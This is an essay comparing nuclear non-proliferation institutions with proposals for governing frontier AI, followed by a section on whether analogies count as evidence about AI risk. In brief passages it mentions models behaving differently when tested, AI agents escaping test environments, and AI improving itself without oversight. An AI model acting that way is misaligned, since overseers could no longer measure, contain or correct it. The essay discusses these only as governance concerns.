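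Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share them, and the other members agreed not to acquire them. In return, these members got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their side of the bargain. Each country declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and inspectors then keep accounts for each plant, much as an auditor would:

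missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 101 kg, 9 kg are missing, more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. This accounting works less well at very large plants. With a measurement error of 1%, a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year could lose 80 kg without anyone being sure. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and swabs. Afina and Lewis point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear materials have measurable signatures, and even a tiny trace can expose secret work.

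These rules were weak at first. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how governments strengthened them after each shock. When India tested a bomb in 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment drew up a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. In the 1990s inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but it applies only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it. A country can still build enrichment plants legally and stop just short of making a weapon.

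Robichaud thinks most countries that could have built a bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. In his view, inspections and scarce materials don't explain most of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that went without them, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Sanctions and the threat of force made cheating riskier. Over time, a norm developed that respectable countries do not seek the bomb.

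### Matching the steps to AI

Proposals to govern AI in the same way usually start from a list of counterparts like this one.

| Nuclear non-proliferation | Closest counterpart in AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Partly. Few companies can make them, but they have countless ordinary uses and emit no radiation |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres | Partly. They are hard to hide, but the same building can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one |
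| Declared stocks | Registers of chips and of model weights | Well for chips, badly for weights |
| Inspections | Evaluations of models | Badly. Experts have no agreed measurement of danger |
| The bargain of 1968 | Access to AI in return for accepting limits | Possible, but the countries and companies in the lead would have to accept limits too |

The comparison is weakest for model weights. The IAEA's accounting works because nuclear material can't be copied, so if someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the stock falls by 8 kg. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. The opening and closing stocks are the same and the material balance equation gives zero, even though there is now a second model that can be copied again.

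So a government that wants to stop weights from spreading has to prevent the first theft or publication, since it can't count on recovering the copies. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He concludes that researchers should not postpone safety work until just before AI becomes very powerful, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.

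Inspections are the other serious problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of how well they can work for missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Either side could check the reading against an objective standard.

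Nobody has an instrument like that for AI. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks, but if it fails, they may only have asked in the wrong way. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a warhead emits the same neutrons whether or not it is being inspected. Some researchers try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

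### An international agency for AI

The founders of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent for AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, whereas the commission licenses American nuclear power stations and can shut them down.

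Robichaud doubts that any agency could yet do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb. There is no comparable agreement about which AI activities are unsafe. Separating civilian from military work, the IAEA's central task, would also miss much of the danger from AI, because a misaligned civilian system could do great harm without any government diverting it to military use.

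The IAEA also inspects mainly countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into some civilian plants but not into their weapons programmes. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would closely monitor countries far from the frontier and leave the leading American and Chinese developers largely alone. Inspecting those developers would require a different precedent, such as the missile treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

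Enforcement is another weakness. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report this to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agency would have even less time to act, since a developer might train and release a new model before diplomats had agreed on how to respond to the last one.

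The second body that Altman mentioned is easier to copy, because a national government can order a company on its territory to admit inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that those on domestic safety are fairly optimistic. One of their proposals is "affirmative safety", which would require a developer to show that certain risks are below a set level before it goes ahead. Other proposals would make the operator liable for a catastrophe and require it to carry insurance, as nuclear plants do. Regulators would still need to know how to measure the risk, but they could begin before China and the United States agree.

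### Chips in place of uranium

Since weights are so hard to control, many proposals focus on the hardware that produces them. The most advanced chips depend on a short chain of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government could require the makers to register each chip, ban chip exports to certain countries, and make data centres report very large training runs. Supporters of this approach, called compute governance, liken chips to uranium only in that both are physical, necessary and made in few places.

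One version, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips to states that stayed out. The name is a little unfortunate because Atoms for Peace, as Robichaud notes, sped up the spread of nuclear capabilities by supplying civilian facilities to countries that were also considering nuclear weapons. The same problem could arise sooner with AI, since a chip supplied for medical research can, without modification, also train a model for cyberattacks.

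Chips differ from uranium in three ways that affect how long the controls would last. They are much easier to smuggle, because they are small and don't set off radiation detectors. Other countries can learn to make them, and China has strong reasons to try. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far less since 1945. As an invented example, suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, 1,250 chips would be enough, and a regulator who still watched only data centres with at least 10,000 chips would miss most of the places that could train such a model.

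Using a model also takes much less hardware than training it. A group that could not afford to train a frontier model might still run a stolen copy. Controlling the largest data centres therefore limits who can create such models, but does little to limit who can use one after its weights get out.

These objections weaken the case for chip controls as a permanent barrier. The controls could still be worth having to gain time, if somebody has a plan for using it. In a study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that the treaty focuses on chips and governments develop the methods early.

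### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A third proposal needs no inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state knows this would happen, so none makes the attempt.

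MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. An advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that the rivals don't have to trust each other. States also already know how to carry out sabotage.

However, the two kinds of deterrence work differently. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment *after* an attack that nobody could mistake for anything else. MAIM threatens action *before* a rival succeeds, so it depends on a guess about what the rival is doing. In simple terms, a state has reason to sabotage a project when

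p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the project will give the rival lasting dominance, L is how much the state would lose if that happened, and C is the state's expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation. L could be enormous, so even a small p might seem to justify an attack, but nobody knows how to estimate p.

Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of those and 5% of the rest. They would raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a harmless project's data centre nearly three-quarters of the time. These figures are invented too, but any search for something rare will produce mostly false alarms unless the false alarm rate is very low.

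Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, to stop those countries from getting nuclear weapons, is a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. As in MAIM, one state attacked another's project because of what it might lead to. But neither Iraq nor Syria could reply with nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both could. If an American strike on a Chinese data centre risks a nuclear war, Chinese leaders may not believe the threat, and then it won't deter them. Threats of cyberattack are more believable because the attacks are less dangerous, but they may only delay a project that keeps backup copies of its weights.

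Other researchers have used deterrence theory to recommend almost the opposite. Hatz describes a paper by Seth Baum and colleagues which suggests that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable to attack, whereas Baum and colleagues want to deter such attacks. Both ideas follow from Cold War theory, so a government can't use that theory to decide which of them suits AI. The choice depends on whether the greater danger is a rival's success or a war over its data centres.

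### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz, who compared AI to the combustion engine, and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They give three reasons. AI is useful across the whole economy, while the most geopolitically important use of splitting the atom is a weapon. AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an ingredient that a few states can withhold from the rest. And a nuclear weapon's value is nearly binary, since even a crude one transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its quality.

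The last reason matters more for policy than it seems. Because a country either has a bomb or doesn't, the 1968 treaty could draw a clear line. If AI improves gradually, any line is partly arbitrary, and a developer just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they considered the idea unproven. Supporters of MAIM are thinking mainly about that case, so the two sides disagree about what AI will become as well as about history.

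Afina and Lewis made a similar argument for the British research institute Chatham House in 2023. They stressed that nuclear weapons require special materials, which makes physical control possible, while AI is software for mass use. Their point about materials has held up better than their claim that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. AI developers have since measured how much their models help with steps towards a biological weapon, and the results are worrying.

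Both pairs of writers also look beyond nuclear arms control for models. Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products in stages, and an international panel like the one that assesses climate science. Horowitz and Kahn mention the organisations that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. These bodies deal with technologies that almost everyone may use, which is an important similarity to AI. But their participants are mostly willing; an airline, for example, gains little from a plane that can't land abroad. They are less useful as models for dealing with a government or company that expects to gain from breaking the rules.

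Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" and argue that a cartel can only work if it controls something that others can't get elsewhere. AI has no equivalent to plutonium, which would be a nearly decisive objection to the nuclear model if control of materials alone explained the bomb's limited spread. But Robichaud's history suggests that countries' own choices mattered too. Poor and isolated countries built the bomb when they were determined enough, and many richer ones that could have built it decided not to. If these choices were the main reason the bomb spread so little, governments might also agree not to build some kinds of AI, even though nobody can control access to the ingredients.

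Countries would be much harder to persuade to give up frontier AI than nuclear weapons, however. Sweden lost little by giving up the bomb, because nuclear weapons had few uses for it and it could keep its nuclear power stations. A country that gave up frontier AI might lose medicines, exports and military strength. A norm against something narrower, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, has a better chance. Governments would also need a way to check whether others were respecting it, which again raises the problem of measurement.

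### Hatz's reply and the Baruch Plan

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list and agrees that nobody should simply copy the IAEA. But she replies that researchers use the nuclear precedent for three purposes that don't require a close similarity. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, to describe competition between states. They also use it to warn about what has failed and to widen the range of options that people take seriously. The Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal from 1946, is a good test of these last two uses.

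In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. It grew out of a report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later headed America's Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself, so that no country could build a bomb while claiming to build a power station. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

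The United States formally proposed handing its most important technology to an international body, which shows that a great power can consider such a step. This widens the range of options for governing AI, even if AI is nothing like uranium. Some researchers have revived the idea for AI, arguing that new technologies may need solutions on the same scale. But the example gives no reason to expect that such a proposal will be accepted.

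The warning is less straightforward. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. The inference is plausible, but as an argument by analogy it holds only if unfairness is the reason the plan failed and the same reason applies to AI.

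Historians can't be sure that the first condition holds. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the Baruch Plan talks, wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If so, a fairer plan would have failed too, and the lesson is about mistrust rather than fairness. Others blame secrecy or domestic politics. Because there was only one Baruch Plan, nobody can test these causes separately. The second condition has stronger support, because China can see that it is behind in advanced chips and can build its own, as the Soviet Union could build its own bomb.

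So the nuclear precedent can serve as a warning with less similarity to AI than a blueprint would need, but the similarities must be relevant to the warning. Hatz partly concedes this when she writes that the three functions benefit from "some minimal commonality". Concepts borrowed from the precedent also need checking. Fujimoto and Benz say they chose it partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. This makes their paper easier to follow, but the disagreement over attacking data centres shows that people can use the same vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions.

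Hatz also selected works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The writers had presumably already decided the comparison was worth making, so it's not surprising that she found uses for it. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but it does little to show that the analogy improves their recommendations.

Her reply therefore works against critics who say the two technologies are too different for nuclear history to be useful. It doesn't address Horowitz and Kahn's main practical complaint, that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time from more promising work, or Gibbons's worry that nuclear analogies misdirect policy. A politician who hears "nuclear" may still remember the Manhattan Project and never get to the warnings. To answer these two objections, a supporter would have to show that studying the nuclear case improved a particular policy.

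### Measuring warheads and measuring models

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. As a compromise, the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, even though a bomber could carry many. Both governments knowingly accepted this flaw because each could count the other's bombers and estimate how large the error might be.

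In November OpenAI proposed a number that might do the same job for AI. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next:

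loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower number means better predictions. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own source code. If the logarithm is natural, as in the formula, this is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

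Under the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a common limit, defined by loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November and described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. The Baruch Plan had been most specific on these matters, and the dispute over punishment helped to defeat it.

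In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later. He supports the aim, which he describes as preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. They would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. That stage has its own alignment problems, and its effects don't show up in the loss from pretraining.

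*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast capabilities would grow if developers could not reduce perplexity any further. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of AI capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, progress that now takes one year would take about two years under a fixed limit, with a range of 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models,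 and thinks a limit would at most halve the speed, because companies that had to stop improving their pretraining would put the effort into reinforcement learning instead.

A limit that halved the pace would still be very useful if companies used the extra time to get better at monitoring. Under the warhead limit, the error from counting each bomber as one warhead would stay within known bounds for the life of the treaty unless somebody built many more bombers. The error in perplexity, by contrast, grows every year as developers get more out of each pretrained model, so a limit that seemed strict in 2026 might allow very dangerous models by 2030.

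The companies don't have a common unit yet either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. An independent body could fix this by testing every model on the same text. It would have to keep the text secret, because a company that trained on it would get a better score without having a better model. It would also need access to unreleased models. There is a precedent in the IAEA, whose inspectors have similar access to the commercial secrets of nuclear plants, but they have it under a treaty. The AI companies have no such treaty, only blog posts.

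A sensible agreement would probably combine several measurements, such as loss, computing power used for reinforcement learning, and results on tests of specific dangerous abilities, and set a date for the parties to revise them. Chips could help because they are the one part of the process that an inspector can count, and the same chips run both stages of training. A limit on total computing power would be harder to avoid by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, although better methods would gradually make it less effective too.

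### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, the day after Pachocki's proposal, Guterres urged countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

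The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned the public's trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account." This comparison is more modest than his earlier idea of an IAEA for AI, because it concerns regulators supervising nuclear companies rather than keeping weapons away from governments. It also fits better, since companies build most frontier AI.

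A year is very little time compared with how long nuclear controls took to develop. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eleven years later, and inspectors didn't get the Additional Protocol until 1997. Robichaud finds this history reassuring and advises people not to despair if the first rules for AI look weak, because governments can strengthen them after a warning. This advice depends on the early warnings being survivable and on governments having decades to respond, as they did with the bomb. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, a rule that takes thirty years to mature will be of little use.

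Political agreement is also further away than it was in 1968. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The industry is divided too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

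The summit also showed what countries without frontier AI would want in return for accepting limits. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them. The non-nuclear states made much the same demand in the 1960s and obtained a right to civilian nuclear technology. Shared pools might be safer than selling the chips, because a pool's operator can see who is using it and cut off a user, which was never possible with a reactor after the sale.

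Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which is probably the easiest part of his proposal to carry out. During the Cold War, governments that couldn't agree on limits still took confidence-building measures to avoid misunderstandings, such as setting up the hotline and warning each other about missile tests. Similarly, a government can report that an AI agent escaped from a test environment without first settling whether perplexity is the right measure of intelligence. If several governments reported such incidents in the same format, they would also learn which measurements had given any warning.

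## Whether analogies should count as evidence about new AI hazards

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people who warn of one, or dismiss the warnings, often reason from comparisons. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they should mostly stop doing this. He accepted comparisons that help a listener picture an idea, and objected only to using them as arguments without the support an argument needs.

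### Barnett's case

Barnett collected ten examples, most of them from people worried about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened advanced AI to superior aliens whom we invite to be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likened an AI takeover to nuclear war because everybody would lose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out.

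Speakers may offer such comparisons as explanations, but listeners take them as reasons to believe something, and Barnett thinks speakers often intend this. A comparison also suggests more than the speaker could defend. Someone told that AI will be like an alien may imagine a creature with no shared history, concepts foreign to ours and a fixed plan to exterminate us. Each of these might or might not be true of a future AI. The listener ends up with a picture far more detailed than any model anyone has of future AI.

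Barnett also complains that people examine only the analogies they dislike. Ajeya Cotra once compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a good upbringing can't guarantee a safe adult. But to show that AI is *likely* to turn on its makers, Cotra would need a reason to think that AI is more like the chimpanzee than the dog. Yet people who accept the chimpanzee analogy are quick to object when AI is compared to Google Maps, because programmers decided how Google Maps should work and wrote its code.

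A more technical analogy compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but modern people use contraception, and some writers conclude that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another. Barnett asks why they don't compare AI training to what a person learns within one lifetime. The researcher Quintin Pope pointed out another problem with the comparison. People in each generation learn from the world they are born into, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separately trained systems than one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city.

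An observation supports the claim that AI is dangerous only if it is more likely when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. With thousands of animals, machines and historical events to choose from, a determined writer could find a frightening comparison, such as nuclear weapons, or a reassuring one, such as cars, whether or not AI is dangerous. The existence of either comparison is therefore almost no evidence about the danger.

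The computer scientist Boaz Barak had made a related case the year before in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, which goes through popular metaphors one at a time. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences from their training data without regard to meaning. Barak accepts that developers train the models to imitate text. He then compares two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The larger version was only slightly better at imitation, giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. But its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2%, compared with 9.2%, which nobody who thought of the model as a parrot would have expected.

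In another metaphor, AI is a new species with a bigger brain, which suggests that it will surpass people at everything, as people surpass chimpanzees. Barak argues that intelligence consists of many skills and that AI will probably be ahead of people in some and behind in others for a long time. The uneven skills of agents in late 2026 fit this prediction fairly well.

Barak thinks the most anyone can say is "This aspect of AI is like X", or that certain AI systems, used in a certain way, are like X. This standard rules out "AI is like a nuclear weapon" but allows "Published weights are like a published bomb design, because nobody can recall either", which a reader can check.

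Even Barak doesn't always keep to this standard. He doubts the story of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. One of his reasons is that humans have learned to spread their investments and take precautions, so a very intelligent AI would also know better than to pursue one goal at any cost. This argument relies on an analogy with humans, but the dispute is about whether an AI would resemble humans in this respect.

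### What defenders of analogies say

Barnett's critics replied that whether a comparison is good depends on the point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks use a shaking string to explain electromagnetic fields, and the comparison works even though you can't tie a field in a knot. In an example close to the debate over who may own AI, one critic said that we are happy for hobbyists to invent programming languages, but not new viruses or new ways to enrich uranium. A writer can use that contrast to introduce the claim that AI belongs with the viruses and the uranium, but an explanation has to support it. By the same standard, "we should regulate AI as we regulate pathogens" is a poor argument, because it applies a whole set of rules to AI without naming the feature that justifies them.

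This reply is right about how to judge a single argument, and Barnett largely agrees with it. The remaining disagreement is about whether people keep to the limited point. Barnett thinks few do, and the critics concede that even a careful speaker tends to choose words that also set a mood.

Some defenders of analogies say that nobody can think or communicate without comparisons. They argue that even a plain statement that AI runs on computer chips reminds listeners of other things that run on chips, and that some of those memories will mislead them. Barnett expects AI systems to develop within human society, trained on human data and filling roles designed for people, and regards this forecast as a simple extension of current trends. A critic replied that extending a trend informally is also reasoning by analogy, with the analogies hidden.

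The point about Barnett's forecast is fair, but it is weaker as a defence of analogies. Even if all thinking starts with comparisons, people have tested only some of the resulting ideas. An engineer may have first pictured electric current as water in a pipe, but trusts Ohm's law because measurements support it.

A third response is to accept analogies as evidence, but to give them less weight than a causal model or a good reference class. There is no sharp line between an analogy and a reference class, and a reference class is better the more readily both sides of a dispute accept it. Either side may answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, as long as they soon move on to discussing which similarities matter.

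People also disagree about which comparisons mislead most. One commenter argued that familiar ones do, because people assume that familiar patterns will continue, whereas those who compare AI to aliens at least admit that they don't know what is coming. Barnett replied that "alien" makes people think of a rather specific Hollywood monster. Among cars, tanks and nuclear weapons, the commenter's worry applies mostly to cars. People know how society made cars safer, so they can easily assume that the same methods will be ready for AI.

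### When each side has its own reference class

People who argue about AI risk call their usual stalemate "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is another new technology, like electricity or the car, and that people adapted to those. The other says that AI would be a more capable group meeting a less capable one, which has gone badly for chimpanzees and for many conquered peoples. The first side then brings up past panics about machines, and the exchange continues. This is the reference class problem again, but here each side has an interest in a particular answer.

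A calculation shows why the game rarely ends. Suppose (with invented numbers) that catastrophes followed in 1% of the cases in the reassuring class and 30% of those in the alarming class. Someone who gives the alarming class a weight of w should estimate the risk as

risk = w × 30% + (1 − w) × 1%

An optimist with w = 10% gets 3.9%, and a pessimist with w = 90% gets 27.1%. If each names ten more members of their favourite class, neither number changes, because each already knew that the other class existed.

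Suppose they both learn something about AI itself that is four times as likely if AI belongs in the alarming class as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds on that class by four. The optimist's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which makes w about 31% and the risk 9.9%. The pessimist's odds go from 9:1 to 36:1, which makes the risk 29.2%, so their estimates now differ by a factor of about three instead of seven.

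To make progress, the players have to find something that one class predicts and the other doesn't, and check for it. They also have to agree roughly on the "four times", which is easier if they write it down before they know the result.

Some people defend scrutinizing reassurances more closely than warnings because the possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the warnings are wrong, the world loses time and some of the benefits of AI, but if the reassurances are wrong, it may be unable to recover. This is a reason to act more cautiously than the estimated risk alone would suggest, but not to raise the estimate, since doing both counts the same consideration twice.

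### How much a comparison changes people's minds

Barnett's worry assumes that comparisons influence people more than they should, and psychologists have tested this. In an experiment in Thomas Gilovich's 1981 paper *Seeing the past in the present*, students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. Some read a version with hints of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. For others, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War. The hints had no bearing on the crisis, but students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention. They did not rate the crisis as more like the Second World War than the others did, so they were probably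 unaware of the effect.

The best-known experiments since then are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. The researchers then asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, longer sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty).

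The table compares Thibodeau and Boroditsky's results with those of later experiments. They ran every experiment in it except the one in the fourth row, which comes from *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014).

| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor in several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
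| 2011, metaphor in one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, word shown separately before a neutral report | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| 2014, metaphor in one word | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, metaphor in one word, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The third row suggests that merely thinking about beasts isn't enough to have an effect, and that the word has to describe crime. In another of the 2011 experiments, people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate further. After "beast", 40% picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% after "virus", but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. So the metaphor seems to work by affecting how people interpret what they read after it. In the first experiment, only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly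 Influence Reasoning*, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

Steen and colleagues added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's views before they read the report. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment. In the largest, with 1,026 people, 56% of those who read the neutral version ranked an enforcement policy first, about the same share as in the other groups. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording.

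Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the result depended on how one policy, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. People had earlier given these programmes an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 the average had fallen to 37. When they combined the data from Steen's largest experiment with new data of their own, 32% of people chose neighbourhood watches after "virus" and 20% after "beast". If these programmes count as enforcement, the virus metaphor made people tougher on crime, contrary to the theory. If they count as reform, the original effect returns, with 34% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 30% after "virus".

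The new ratings justify the second reading, but a scoring rule that researchers change after a failed replication is less convincing than one they set beforehand. The last row of the table is better evidence, because people in that experiment chose only between street patrols and education reform. The gap was about eight points, less than half the gap in the first experiments. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in the same experiment, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that the metaphor mattered more than party.

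Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, call their test on 115 people a success, but the evidence for that is weak. About a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. The effect was just significant on a one-sided test when those answers were excluded (a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07), and it wasn't significant when they were included. Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor can shift opinion by a few points in some circumstances, but that the early results overstated the effect.

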